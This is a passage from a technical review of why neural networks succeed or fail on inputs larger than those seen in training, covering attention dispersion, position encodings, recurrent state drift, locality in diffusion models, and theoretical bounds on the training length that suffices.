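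Attention that is too sharp causes errors when the answer depends on many parts of the input. In *SSA*, Naim, Bhar and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to judge whether every number in a sequence is positive, using numbers mostly between −2 and 2. When a test sequence included 70, nearly all the attention went to it, and the network answered that every number was positive. The same networks did well on sequences much longer than those in training when the numbers stayed in the usual range. That success is weak evidence of generalization to longer sequences unless true and false cases were balanced, because a long random sequence almost always contains a negative number.

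### Shrinking variation

Even if attention treats all parts correctly, averaging over more of them makes its output vary less from one input to the next, provided the averaged values are independent. With equal weights, going from three objects to seven reduces the standard deviation to √(3/7), or about 65%, of its former value. The next layer then receives numbers that cluster more tightly than those it trained on.

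Li and colleagues proved that this variance goes to zero as the number of tokens n grows, provided the tokens are independent and their vectors average to zero. Real text meets neither condition, but they found the same trend in Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model from 2024. The standard deviation of a first-layer attention output fell roughly as 1/√n for random tokens without position information, and it also fell clearly for ordinary sentences.

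To check whether this drift causes errors, they added layer normalisation, which rescales each output vector to a standard mean and spread, directly after the attention step. At 1,024 items, accuracy rose from 78.0% to 81.0% on the priority task and from 67.6% to 71.7% on lookup. Each gain recovers only about 13% of the accuracy lost between 16 and 1,024 items, because layer normalisation standardises the vector as a whole, while its individual components still vary less between inputs as the inputs get longer. Combining layer normalisation with adaptive temperature gave 84.0% on the priority task.

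Longer training inputs helped far more. Li and colleagues trained the lookup network on sets of up to 256 items instead of 16, gradually increasing the size. Its accuracy at 16,384 items rose from 17.8% to 77.8% with the same softmax. Part of the gain comes from a smaller jump in length, since 16,384 is 64 times 256 but 1,024 times 16. However, the network trained on up to 16 items scored only 67.6% at 64 times its training length, so the smaller jump doesn't explain the whole gain. The proof of dispersion shows that attention eventually fails, but the training data strongly affect the input length at which it does.

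### Positions without training

Attention by itself ignores the order of the parts, so most transformers add information about position. The simplest method gives each position its own learned vector. If training sequences have at most 16 tokens, the vector for position 17 never affects the training loss, so it keeps its random starting values or, if training uses weight decay, shrinks toward zero.

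In *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize*, Singh, Mishra and Raut (2026) measured the effect with a single attention head. They trained it to copy the second-to-last token in sequences of 8 to 16 tokens, then tested it on sequences of up to 48. With learned position vectors, accuracy was perfect within the training range and about 7% beyond it, compared with 5% for guessing. On longer sequences, the head kept attending to a fixed position inside the training range.

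They compared this with rotary encoding, which rotates the vectors of the two tokens being compared by angles proportional to their positions. Position then affects the score only through the difference between the angles, which depends only on the distance between the tokens. A head that has learned to attend to the previous token therefore does so at any length. Its strongest attention was on the correct token in every test, but accuracy still fell gradually to 83% at length 48 because of dispersion. On the curve that Singh and colleagues fitted, the weight on the correct token dropped from about 0.87 at length 16 to 0.54 at length 48.

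In the same task, untrained position vectors caused an immediate collapse, while dispersion caused a slow decline. Of the effects described so far, untrained position vectors are therefore the better candidate to explain a sudden failure just past the training size.

Some rules need a different kind of information than relative distance. *A Positional Realizability Theory of Length Generalization in Single-Head Attention* (2026) tests 25 combinations of a position encoding and a rule, and only four still work at three times the training length. The table shows results for training at length 20 and testing at length 60.

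| Encoding | Rule | Accuracy at length 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Rotary | Previous token | 87% |
| Rotary | Token a fixed three steps away | 100% |
| Learned position vectors | First token | 100% |
| Fixed wave-shaped position vectors | First token | 83% |
| Rotary | Copy the sequence | 10% |
| Rotary | Reverse the sequence | 14% |

Learned vectors work for the first token because its position never changes. Rotary encoding fails at copying and reversing because the distance to the required token grows with sequence length, so a longer sequence involves distances that did not occur in training.

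New distances between tokens can cause errors even when every position is familiar. In *Distance generalization in transformers*, Nevermann and Gros (2026) separated new distances from new positions by keeping every input at 256 tokens. They trained transformers to copy ten tokens after a delay of 15 to 25 tokens, then tested them on other delays as well. All versions did well at the trained delays. At other delays, the version with rotary position encoding did worst and the one with no position encoding did best. A transformer without position encoding can still infer the order of tokens because each token receives information only from earlier ones.

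A test can be designed to rule out both problems. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) limits questions about a position to the first twenty places, all of which occur in training, and lengthens test inputs only by adding places that no question asks about. Scattering the training objects in the row of coloured shapes covers every position and every distance between two objects.

A model can also be trained on the missing position labels without longer inputs. *The Role of Sparsity for Length Generalization in Transformers* (Golowich, Jelassi and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that splits a short training sequence in two and skips a random number of position labels between the halves. Short sequences then include labels and distances that would otherwise occur only in long ones.

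### Hidden states that leave their usual range

A recurrent network stores what it has read in a hidden state, a fixed-size list of numbers. It has no attention weights to disperse. In Mamba and many other recent designs, the update has the form

hₜ = Aₜ hₜ₋₁ + Bₜ xₜ

Here xₜ is the new part of the input, hₜ₋₁ is the previous state, and Aₜ and Bₜ determine how much of each to keep. On a long input, repeated updates can produce states that never occur on short ones.

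In *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models*, Buitrago Ruiz and Gu (2025) found that the internal state of Mamba-2, a language model trained on sequences of 2,048 tokens, drifts on longer inputs. In the smallest version they measured, the standard deviation of the state almost doubled between positions 2,048 and 8,192. They proposed that recurrent models fail on long inputs because training has covered only some of the states that long inputs produce.

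They tested this by changing the starting state. Normally, each training sequence starts from a state of zero. In a method called state passing, sequences usually start from the final state of an unrelated sequence instead. The training sequences are still 2,048 tokens long. After 100 extra training steps, about 0.02% of the original training, the Mamba-2 models kept their prediction quality on sequences of 32,000 tokens.

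Starting from plain random noise hardly helped, and noise with the same mean and variance as real final states failed for the largest model. The starting states had to resemble the ones that long inputs produce. Large states alone weren't the problem, because the model trained with state passing had even larger ones at almost all positions.

This is stronger evidence than the drift alone, because changing only which states training covers removed most of the failure. The effect was smaller on copying, which requires exact memory. A small Mamba-2 trained to copy strings of 50 to 100 tokens got 27% of characters right on strings of 300 tokens without state passing and 47% with it.

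Kamber and Parhi (2026), in *Large Learning Rates Impair Length Generalization*, argue that the range of training states can't fully explain why networks fail on longer sequences. They studied simple linear recurrent networks, where many solutions agree exactly up to the training length but can differ arbitrarily beyond it. Larger learning rates, which change the weights more at each step, led to solutions that did worse on long sequences. This is consistent with the state-passing result, because state passing adds training examples that rule out some of the bad solutions.

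Longer inputs require new internal states for some rules but not for others. A recurrent network needs only two states, "odd" and "even", to decide whether a string has an odd number of 1s, and both occur in very short strings. But to decide whether there are more 1s than 0s, it has to track the difference between the two counts, which can be far larger in a string of 500 symbols than in one of 40. This fits the results of Butoi and colleagues. Their simple recurrent network mastered the first task but not the second, while their LSTM, whose memory cell can keep adding to a count, mastered both.

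## Why did one network trained on three objects reach seven and another stop at three?

The closest controlled test of this question uses networks that draw scenes instead of classifying them. In *Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion*, Bradley (2025) trained several networks on the same pictures of one to three objects, then had them draw scenes with more objects. One network could draw up to seven objects and another only three, even though both had the same architecture and received the same information about each picture.

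The networks are conditional diffusion models, which generate an image from a description called the condition. In training, a program adds random noise to a real picture, and the network learns to estimate the clean picture from the noisy one and the condition. To generate a new image, the program starts with pure noise and applies the network many times, removing a little noise each time. The model outputs a value for every pixel rather than choosing among labels. Its compositional input is the condition, which here is a set of locations where the network should draw objects, one at each location.

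### The same pictures with different instructions

The pictures come from CLEVR, a program that renders simple solid shapes on a plain floor. Bradley made 500,000 pictures for each number of objects and supplied the locations in three ways.

The full-grid network received a 16-by-16 grid laid over the picture, with a marker in every cell that contained the centre of an object. The one-marker network received the same grid, but with only one randomly chosen object marked. The list network received a list of ten slots, with each object's coordinates in a random slot and the other slots empty.

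A separate classifier counted the objects in 1,024 generated images per test. A network passed at K locations if at least half of its images contained K objects and at least 90% contained K − 2 or more. Its limit is the largest K for which it passed at every number of locations from 1 to K.

| Network | Limit when trained on 1 object | Trained on 1–3 | Trained on 1–5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full grid | 1 | 7 | 10 |
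| One marker | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| List | not reported | 3 | 6 |

The standard, which Bradley describes as "sometimes succeeds", is lenient. A network can pass at seven locations even if nearly half of its images lack an object or two. The classifier also counts objects anywhere in the picture, so an object in the wrong place can make up for a missing one. The classifier can't count past ten, so a measured limit of ten may be the classifier's rather than the network's.

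Some of the limits don't meet the stated rule. At its limit of two, the one-marker network drew exactly two objects in only 38% of images, so it meets the rule only if images with three objects also count as having two. At its limit of six, the list network trained on one to five objects drew six or more in only 40% of images.

The full-grid network's result of seven is more solid. It drew exactly seven objects in 79% of images and six in most of the rest, about what we would expect if it had an independent 3% chance of losing each object. At that rate, it would still draw all the objects in 78% of images with eight locations, enough to pass easily, but it failed at eight. Accumulated error therefore doesn't explain why it stopped at seven.

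### What the training pictures left open

An obvious reason for the one-marker network's failure is that its training conditions never contained two markers. They were consistent with both "draw an object at every marker" and "draw an object at one of the markers", so this is another case where the training data left the rule undecided.

Its results suggest that the number of markers did not affect how many objects it drew. If it always drew one, two or three objects equally often, as in its training pictures, it would draw at least two objects in 67% of images and at least three in 33%, which gives a limit of two. With training pictures of one to five objects, the same behavior would give a limit of three. Both match the measured limits. Given two markers, the network drew one object in 342 images, two in 387 and three in 293, close to an even split.

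When each training picture contained only one object, the full-grid and one-marker set-ups were identical, and the resulting network always drew one object, however many markers it received. Adding two-object pictures with both objects marked raised the full-grid limit from one object to five. When Bradley used pictures of one to three objects and marked a random number of them, the limit was also five, compared with two when only one object was marked and seven when all were.

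The list network's training lists included two and three locations, so a lack of information can't explain its failure. The locations went into random slots, so every slot was trained. Only lists with more than three filled slots were new. One plausible reason for the difference is that a place in the picture always has the same grid cell. In the list, the same place can appear as a pair of coordinates in any of ten slots, and the network has to learn how coordinates correspond to places. Bradley didn't test this explanation separately.

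### Local conditional scores

Bradley's own explanation concerns how far apart things can be and still affect each other in the network's calculations. At each step, the network changes every pixel in the direction that makes the noisy picture more probable under the condition. This direction is the score, the gradient of log p(x | c), where x is the noisy picture and c the condition. In a local conditional score, the change at pixel i depends only on a small set Nᵢ of pixels and a small set Lᵢ of conditions:

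score at pixel i = the component of ∇ log p(x restricted to Nᵢ | c restricted to Lᵢ) at pixel i

For CLEVR, Nᵢ is usually the pixel's neighbourhood, and Lᵢ contains the marker next to the pixel, if there is one. A network with such scores does the same calculation around a marker whether the picture contains two other objects or six, so it doesn't need to have learned anything about scenes of seven objects.

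Bradley proves that these scores are equivalent to a particular compositional structure, a special case of one that Bradley, Nakkiran and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms of Projective Composition of Diffusion Models*, had defined. The picture must divide into separate regions, each controlled by one location and independent of the others:

p(picture | K locations) = p(rest of the picture) × p(region 1 | location 1) × … × p(region K | location K)

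The logarithm turns this product into a sum. Differentiating with respect to a pixel in region 1 leaves only the term for region 1, so the score there depends only on that region and its location. Diffusion adds noise to each pixel independently, so the regions stay independent at every noise level.

Conversely, if the score in one region never depends on pixels in another, the log-probability has no term that links the two regions. It is therefore a sum of separate terms, which makes the probability a product.

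CLEVR pictures only approximate this structure, because objects can hide or shade each other. Bradley also proves that nearly independent regions have nearly local scores, and that the approximation improves as noise increases. This helps because generation starts at high noise, when the network determines how many objects there are and roughly where they go.

The theorem describes the correct scores for such pictures. It doesn't guarantee that training on one to three objects will find them.

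### Did the successful networks work locally?

Some earlier evidence suggested that diffusion networks work locally when they have no detailed instructions to follow. *Towards a Mechanistic Explanation of Diffusion Model Generalization* (Niedoba, 2025) combined many simple denoisers that each use local information, and the results looked much like the output of trained networks.

Bradley also tested how the predictions depended on the location markers. Each network received four locations, although no training picture had contained more than three objects. Bradley removed one location at a time and measured how much the prediction changed at selected pixels. In the full-grid network at high noise, each place responded strongly only to its own marker. In the one-marker network, the marked places either responded to no marker or also responded to distant ones. The list network's responses to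 the locations weren't local either, and its predictions also depended on distant pixels. At low noise, all the networks mostly ignored the locations and filled in details from nearby pixels.

To compare more networks, Bradley calculated what share of the markers' total influence on the marked places fell on each marker's own place. Across seven networks, each measured at three stages of training, those with a higher share extrapolated further beyond their training size. Bradley calls the correlation strong but gives no coefficient.

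A correlation like this is partly built into the measurement, because if a network draws an object at every marker, removing a marker has to change the picture at that place. The correlation can't show whether local scores cause a network to handle larger scenes, so Bradley changed the architecture to test this.

### Forcing the network to work locally

The modified network processes the 128-by-128-pixel picture in overlapping patches of 40 by 40 pixels. For each patch, it receives only the patch's position and the locations inside it. It removes some noise from the whole patch but keeps only the central 8-by-8-pixel cell, and the program assembles these cells into the full picture. The training pictures and their locations were the same as before.

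| Set-up | Trained on | Ordinary limit | Local limit | Share of local network's images with at least that many objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One marker | 1 object | 1 | 5 | 74% |
| One marker | 1–3 objects | 2 | 9 | 65% |
| One marker | 1–5 objects | 3 | 10 | 74% |
| List | 1–3 objects | 3 | 9 | 43% |

The most surprising result is in the first row, where a network that had never processed a picture with two objects could draw five, although some of them merged. When Bradley enlarged the patches to the size of the whole picture, the one-marker network failed again. This makes it unlikely that a feature of the patch method other than patch size produced the improvement.

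The limits of nine may be overstated. The list network's 43% doesn't meet Bradley's own standard, and the network often put objects in the wrong places, even in scenes of up to three. The one-marker network had learned that pictures can contain up to two unmarked objects, so some objects in its nine-object pictures may be extras that replaced missing ones. Even so, neither ordinary network came close to nine.

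A patch covers about a tenth of the picture, so even in a scene of nine objects it contains only a few. The whole scene is far outside the training distribution, but most of its patches resemble those in the training scenes. Neighbourhoods similar to those in the training graphs helped Yehudai and colleagues' graph networks in the same way.

Locality in the picture helps only if each instruction concerns a particular place. Bradley also trained networks that received the colours of the objects but not their locations. Training on one to three objects gave a limit of four colours, and training on one to five gave seven, but by a weaker standard that required all the objects in only a quarter of images. At seven colours, 16 of 64 images had all seven. Bradley suggests, on preliminary evidence, that a network might keep colours separate in its internal features instead of in regions of the picture,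 in which case the same theory would apply.

### When the network receives only a number

Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, conditioned their networks on even less information, a single number specifying how many small circles to draw. They trained the networks on 10,000 pictures of two to seven circles and tested them on zero, one, eight and nine.

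The networks drew every familiar number correctly but averaged 52.5% accuracy on new ones. The three training runs differed only in their random seeds, yet their results varied widely. One run drew the empty picture correctly but failed at 1, 8 and 9. Another usually got 1, 8 and 9 right but drew up to three circles when the correct number was zero.

Sethi and colleagues also changed one part of the design at a time. The table gives the average and standard deviation of three runs.

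| Design | Accuracy on 0, 1, 8 and 9 |
|---|---|
| Standard transformer | 52.5% ± 34.5 |
| Number encoded as a set of waves | 20.4% ± 11.8 |
| Number encoded as a rotated vector | 36.3% ± 1.3 |
| Number adjusts the activations in every layer | 72.5% ± 3.3 |
| Transformer with 14 times as many weights | 72.1% ± 22.0 |
| Convolutional network (U-Net) | 79.6% ± 4.7 |

As in Bradley's experiments, the format of the instruction seems to matter even when its content stays the same. But most of these differences are uncertain, because each design had only three runs and the results varied widely. The same caution applies to Bradley, who reports only one result for each set-up. The grid's lead over the list, seven objects to three, is easier to trust because the grid also did better after training on one to five objects.

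Sethi and colleagues found no benefit from increasing the training set from 10,000 to 80,000 pictures. This is weak evidence about counting, because they used a version of the task with larger circles in random positions, and the standard network drew only 55% of the familiar numbers correctly. They also asked eight pretrained image generators for one to ten red circles, and the best was right 58% of the time.

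A count alone doesn't fit the structure in Bradley's theorem. If a picture must contain exactly nine circles, a circle in one region leaves only eight for the others, so the regions aren't independent and the network has to coordinate the whole picture. Some runs still drew eight and nine circles reliably, so local scores can't be the only way to get one or two objects past the training range.

Fixing the positions makes counting easier even within the training range. In *When Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generate Multiple Objects?*, Jeong, Uselis and colleagues (2026) trained diffusion models to draw one to ten spheres. With moderate amounts of data, the models often drew the wrong number, but they did much better when each sphere in the training pictures had its own section of a fixed layout. Jeong and colleagues also object that Bradley's networks are hard to compare with ordinary image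 generation because those networks depend on explicit locations.

### What carries over to classifiers

Bradley didn't test classifiers, and the theorem doesn't directly apply to them, because a classifier has one output for the whole picture instead of one for each pixel. But the early layers of a classifier can still recognise each object from the pixels around it. That part of the work is the same with seven objects as with three, except where objects crowd each other.

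The classifier must then combine its local results into one label, and local processing doesn't guarantee that this step is correct. For some rules, a simple combination is enough. To recognise a mixed row with any number of squares, a network can detect red and blue separately, take the maximum of each over the row and check that both are high.

The matching rule is harder because two matching objects can be at opposite ends of the row, where no small patch contains both. A network could still detect each of the ten kinds of object locally, add up the detections for each kind and answer "yes" if any total reaches two. But it would have to learn a separate total for every kind and would need training examples with matches of each one. Forcing the early layers to be local doesn't make the network learn these totals.

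Locality helps even less when the rule depends on the order of distant objects, as the reading-order rule in the Game of Hidden Rules does. A network that could only use nearby objects would get this rule wrong on small boards as well as large ones.

Image generators have similar trouble when objects affect each other. In *Catastrophic Compositional Generation*, Soiffer, Squires and colleagues (2026) trained diffusion models on pictures of rooms, very few of which contained two particular objects together. They tried to generate both objects by adding the scores for each and subtracting the score for an ordinary room. This sometimes produced a couch with a painting, which occupy different parts of the picture, but never a couch with a coffee table, which share the floor. The comparison is based on sample images, not a systematic count.

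The same paper shows that independence isn't enough if the network's scores are inaccurate. In a simple two-dimensional test with independent parts, adding the exact scores gave nearly the right distribution. Adding scores learned from 10,000 examples gave an error about three and a half times as large, because the combined examples fell where training data were scarce.

Jeong and colleagues tested a relation directly by training models to draw one sphere at a given angle from another, with some combinations of angle and colour left out of the training set. As more combinations were left out, accuracy on them fell further for angles than for counts or for the colours of two objects. With half of the combinations missing, the models' counts were usually off by only one, while their wrong angles followed no clear pattern. The test shows that relations are hard to recombine, but it doesn't show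 that they fail on larger scenes, because the number of objects didn't increase.

The one-marker network failed because its instructions described only one object in each picture. Ordinary classification labels may cause the same problem, since a yes-or-no label for a whole scene describes even less. Training a classifier to name every object as well as answer the question might therefore help it with larger scenes, although none of these experiments tested that. Slot models go further and divide a scene by object instead of by place, so later layers can compare any two objects, however far apart.

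## Which rules can be learned from short inputs, and how long must those inputs be?

Butoi and colleagues trained transformers on strings of up to 40 symbols. On much longer strings, the transformers could tell whether there were more 1s than 0s, but not whether the number of 1s was odd. Locality can't explain the difference, because both answers depend on the whole string. Researchers have therefore tried to predict from the rule itself whether a network will extend it, and to calculate how long the training inputs must be. Most of this work is about transformers that read strings, and nearly all the proofs assume an idealised learner rather than ordinary training.

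### Rules with short programs

The best-known prediction of this kind is the RASP-L conjecture, which Zhou and colleagues based on their language of simple transformer operations. Each line of a RASP-L program works on the whole sequence at once and takes up at most one layer. A program can't contain loops, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. It can check which of two positions comes first or move to a neighbouring position, but it can't do other arithmetic with positions, such as finding the middle of the input.

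The conjecture predicts that transformers that write their output one token at a time will succeed on longer inputs under three conditions: a single transformer can find the correct next token at every length, a short RASP-L program describes how to do so, and the training data are varied enough that no shorter program fits them.

Counting upwards meets these conditions. The input gives two endpoints, such as 2 and 5, and the transformer has to write 2 3 4 5 and then stop. The program looks up the endpoints and the last number written. If that number is the upper endpoint, it stops, and otherwise it adds one. The program doesn't depend on how many numbers there are. Transformers trained on sequences of up to 50 numbers were almost perfect on sequences of 100, but those trained on sequences of a single length didn't generalise at all.

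Deciding whether a string has an odd number of 1s doesn't meet the conditions. The obvious method reads one bit at a time and updates the answer, which takes as many steps as there are bits. Adding up the bits first would avoid this step-by-step updating, but a network trained on short strings hasn't learned to handle larger totals. On both this task and ordinary addition, transformers did no better than chance on inputs five or more tokens longer than those in training.

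Zhou and colleagues also used the conjecture to predict what would help networks extrapolate, which is better evidence for it than sorting known successes from known failures. In ordinary addition, carries move from right to left while the transformer writes from left to right. Writing the answer backwards, with markers that show which digits belong together, allows a much shorter program. Most networks trained on this format with more than 40 digits solved 50-digit sums with the longest possible chain of carries. None did when the digits were in the usual order, even with the same markers.

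A short program for a rule shows that a transformer could carry out the rule simply, but it doesn't guarantee that training will find that simple solution. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) raises this doubt about large networks in particular, because their random starting weights mix many computations together and training may not isolate the simple one.

### A test on generated tasks

Zhou and colleagues chose their seven tasks by hand. Cheng (2025) generated tasks automatically in *Beyond Memorization*, a master's thesis at the University of Washington, by combining RASP-L operations and keeping the shortest program for each task. This produced 1,382 tasks, each of which turns a string of 0s and 1s into an output of the same length. Cheng trained transformers on 137 of them.

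The networks were almost perfect on the lengths they were trained on and scored close to 0% on longer strings. In about 13% of cases, the network wrote the right symbols but didn't stop. It is unclear which lengths were used in training, because the thesis gives the range as 21 to 30 symbols but, in its results, counts those lengths as new and anything up to 20 as trained on.

In one of Zhou and colleagues' tasks, finding the most common symbol in a string, the output format greatly affected accuracy. When the network had to write that symbol once, it scored 98% on strings of 41 to 50 symbols and 92% on strings of 91 to 100. When it had to write the symbol once for every symbol in the input, it scored 0% on both. Supplying the correct length raised these scores to 93% and 90%.

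Cheng concludes that the conjecture is wrong, but the experiment doesn't quite test it. In a RASP-L program, each output symbol has the same position as an input symbol, so copying the input is trivial. Cheng's transformers had to write their output after the input. To copy the twelfth symbol, they had to find it in a long string of 0s and 1s, and Zhou and colleagues had already listed copying with repeated symbols among the tasks on which transformers should fail. The programs were short, but they didn't compute the next token, which is what the transformers had to predict. One of the example tasks also applies a logical "or" to positions, which RASP-L doesn't appear to allow.

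This may not be the whole explanation. Cheng also inserted unique words into the strings as landmarks, which should have made each place easier to find, but accuracy on longer strings didn't improve. The generated tasks are still weak evidence against the conjecture, though they show that it predicts little once the output format changes.

### What an ideal learner eventually finds

Nobody has defined RASP-L precisely enough to prove that a task has no RASP-L program. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang et al., 2024) therefore uses a related language, C-RASP. A C-RASP program can count the positions so far that meet a condition, add and subtract such counts, and compare them. For example, it can recognise strings with more 1s than 0s by counting both and comparing the totals.

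Their guarantee is a form of identification in the limit, an idea that the computer scientist E. Mark Gold introduced in 1967. A learner receives more and more data about an unknown rule. It identifies the rule in the limit if, from some point on, its guess is always correct. It doesn't have to detect when it has reached that point.

For each length n, Huang and colleagues' learner starts with all transformers that can read n tokens and keeps those that reproduce the rule exactly on every input of up to n/2 tokens. From these it picks one with the lowest, or very nearly the lowest, complexity. Complexity is the sum of the number of layers and attention heads, the numerical precision, the size of the weights and a penalty for attention between distant positions.

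They proved that this learner eventually gets every input of up to n tokens right, while its complexity stays within a fixed limit, if and only if a single idealised transformer can apply the rule at all lengths with restricted information about position. This transformer can use position only through patterns that repeat at regular intervals, such as odd and even positions, and relations between tokens within a fixed distance of each other. Every rule with a C-RASP program that has the same restriction meets this condition.

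The proof works because the limit on complexity leaves only finitely many algorithms to choose from. Each wrong algorithm gives a wrong answer at some input length, and the learner rejects it once the training inputs are that long. When the inputs are long enough to rule out every wrong algorithm, only correct ones remain, but the theorem doesn't give that length.

Huang and colleagues show that a rule lies outside the class by cutting a long input in half. Suppose one person knows the first half and sends a message to another person, who knows the second half and must work out everything the transformer computes on it. For rules in the class, the message only needs to grow with the logarithm of the input length. Checking whether the two halves are identical requires a message as long as the first half, so that rule is outside the class. Copying arbitrary strings and adding long numbers are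 also outside it. A separate proof shows that no C-RASP program can check whether the number of 1s in an input is odd.

The matching rule passes this test if the number of kinds is fixed. The first person only has to say which of the ten kinds have appeared and whether any have matched. This takes eleven yes-or-no answers for a row of any length. A C-RASP program can count each kind and check whether any count has reached two. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) describes an extended language, C\*-RASP, with a similar guarantee for a growing set of symbols.

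Huang and colleagues also trained ordinary transformers on eight algorithmic tasks and 17 simple formal languages, with inputs of up to 50 tokens. They found C-RASP programs for 13 of the languages and proved that the other four have none. On strings of 101 to 150 symbols, the transformers succeeded on the 13 languages with programs and failed on the other four. One of those four looks very easy, since it only requires ignoring every e and checking whether the last remaining symbol is b. Transformers can in principle solve all of these tasks. *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025) points out that C-RASP therefore makes finer distinctions than theories of what transformers can express.

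The predictions look less reliable for classifiers. The language of repeated 01s has a simple C-RASP program, which checks that every prefix has either as many 0s as 1s or one more, and that the whole string has equal numbers of each. Yet the best of Butoi and colleagues' transformers scored only 86% on it. Huang and colleagues trained their networks on formal languages to predict which symbols could come next, whereas Butoi and colleagues used one label for the whole string. Butoi and colleagues also tested at up to twelve times the training length, compared with three times for Huang and colleagues. Either difference could explain the lower score.

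### How long the training inputs must be

Chen, Ma and Li (*Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization*, 2025) ask how much data such a learner needs. They give every rule a complexity, such as the number of states in the smallest machine that computes it. The length complexity N(c) is the smallest length such that any two different rules of complexity c or less disagree on some input no longer than that.

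No learner can always find the true rule from inputs shorter than N(c). Two different rules can then agree on all the training inputs, and whichever one the learner chooses, the other could be the true rule. N(c) is also enough for a learner that always picks the simplest rule that fits. The rule it picks can't be more complex than the true rule, so if the two were different, they would disagree on a training input and the chosen rule wouldn't fit.

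For finite automata, which read one symbol at a time and move between c states, inputs of up to 2c − 2 symbols are enough. A two-state automaton can decide whether the number of 1s is odd, so strings of two symbols settle that rule. Chen and colleagues also studied rules with one counting step,

answer "yes" if a · (number of 1s) − b · (length) − d > 0

where a, b and d are whole numbers between −T and T, and a is positive. Inputs with a length of order T² are enough here. Long inputs are necessary because similar thresholds, such as "more than half" and "more than three fifths", give the same answer on most short strings.

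The learner in these results receives every input up to the required length and searches all the rules in order of complexity. Finding the smallest automaton that fits is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in general. Chen and colleagues chose this learner because gradient descent is hard to analyze mathematically, and they list the difference between this learner and gradient descent as one possible reason real transformers fail.

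The required length becomes impossible to calculate once rules can use two counting steps, one applied to the results of the other. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026) proved this in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* using equations in whole numbers, such as x · y = z. Mathematicians have long known that no algorithm can decide for every such equation whether it has a solution. Yang and colleagues turn each equation into a C-RASP program that accepts a string only if the counts of its symbols solve the equation. For x = 2 and y = 3, part of the string has two x's followed by three blocks of two z's each, and the program uses counts to check that the blocks are the same size.

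If the equation has no solution, the program accepts nothing, so it is the same rule as "always answer no". Suppose someone could calculate a sufficient training length for programs of this size. They could then run the program on every string up to that length. If it accepted none of them, it would be the same rule as "always answer no", and the equation would have no solution. This method would determine whether any such equation has a solution, which is impossible.

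A sufficient length still exists for every program size, but it grows faster than any function an algorithm can compute, so no general method can determine when the training inputs are long enough. The result covers transformers with two or more layers that don't round numbers inside attention. It concerns the rules of a given size that need the longest inputs, and a particular rule may need only short ones.

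Chen and colleagues found a bound on the required input length for some rules with two counting steps, but those rules can't contain fixed limits such as "at most four more opening than closing brackets". Yang and colleagues proved an exponential bound for transformers that round numbers to a fixed precision everywhere, as real computers do.

| Kind of rule | Measure of complexity | Training length that suffices |
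|---|---|---|
| Finite automaton | c states | 2c − 2 |
| Context-free grammar | Length of its description | No computable bound |
| One counting step | Constants up to T | Order of T² |
| Two counting steps, no fixed limits | Constants up to T, K counts in the first step | T to a power proportional to K |
| Two counting steps, general | Size of the program | No computable bound |
| Transformer with fixed precision | Precision, width and number of layers | Exponential |

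The last bound can't be much smaller. A one-layer transformer with p bits of precision can recognise strings with at least 2ᵖ a's, and that rule differs from "always no" only on strings of at least 2ᵖ symbols, which is over a million for p = 20. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) gets a much smaller, polynomial bound by measuring strings in compressed form, where a long run of repeated symbols counts as short, though the network still has to read the full string.

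The impossibility result also applies to gradient descent, because it holds even for an ideal learner with complete data. The positive bounds don't necessarily apply, because gradient descent may fit all the training inputs and still learn a different rule.

### Replacing a long input with a short one

In *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers*, Izzo, Nichani and Lee (2025) ask up to what length two networks must give nearly the same output to guarantee that they do so at every length. If one network computes the true rule and the other is the trained one, this length is a sufficient training length, however training found the weights.

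The proof replaces each long input with a short one on which both networks behave almost the same as they did on the long one. Suppose a network only averages over its input. A row of 600 red and 400 blue squares gives the same average as a row of three red and two blue, so a network that is right about the short row is also right about the long one. The short input has to preserve the relevant proportions for both networks at once, including those that depend on position.

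For networks with one layer, the sufficient length is at most of the order of the larger of

2^(p/γ) and L²Δ⁷S⁶τ² / ε²

Here p is the number of bits of precision, and γ is the smallest gap between the highest attention score and any lower one. L measures the size of the weights, S is the number of different symbols, and ε is the error allowed. The network can use positions that repeat with period Δ and relations between tokens up to τ places apart. The first term ensures that the input is long enough for attention to go only to the highest-scoring tokens. This requires scores that grow with the logarithm of the length.

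Increasing the kinds of object from two to ten multiplies the second term by 5⁶, or about 16,000. This is an upper limit, so the length a network needs in practice may be far smaller. For a class of two-layer networks, the bound can grow exponentially with the size of the first layer's weights.

Izzo and colleagues trained small networks on three kinds of task to check the direction of these effects. As the test inputs got longer, the error rose and then levelled off. This final error was lower after training on longer inputs, and higher for rules with a longer period or more symbols. The experiments don't test the exact powers in the formula.

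A guarantee about average error also requires short and long inputs to resemble each other. If short strings contain only some of the symbols and strings above a certain length contain only the others, training on the short strings doesn't help with the long ones. This switch can happen at any length, so there is no general bound on the training length needed unless we assume that no such switch occurs. The same problem arises with scenes if some kinds of object appear only in large scenes.

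### A few long strings or many short ones

All these bounds assume that the learner gets every input up to the required length. With a random sample, the number of strings matters as well as their length. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn, 2026) analyses both together for transformers with fixed precision and no position encoding.

Such a transformer behaves like an automaton that never returns to a state it has left. To check for an a, then later a b, then later another a, it moves to a new state after finding each letter and stays in the last one. Henry and colleagues build a similar automaton that tracks whether the trained network and the true rule have disagreed. Its longest path has at most C steps. If the network and the rule agree on every string of up to C symbols, they agree on all strings. If the learner only gets strings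 shorter than C, there is no such guarantee, however many it gets.

At exactly C symbols, very few random strings go through all the steps. If each of s symbols is equally likely, the chance of moving on at each symbol may be only 1/s. The share of strings of length K that are certain to reach a final state is then at least

a(K) = probability of C or more successes in K tries, each with a chance of 1/s

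The guarantee requires a number of strings proportional to 1/a(K). The next table shows this for two symbols and C = 10. Its third column gives the number of strings as a multiple of the number required if every string reached a final state.

| Length of training strings | Share reaching a final state | Strings required | Total symbols required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 1,024 | 10,240 |
| 15 | 15% | 6.6 | 99 |
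| 25 | 89% | 1.1 | 28 |
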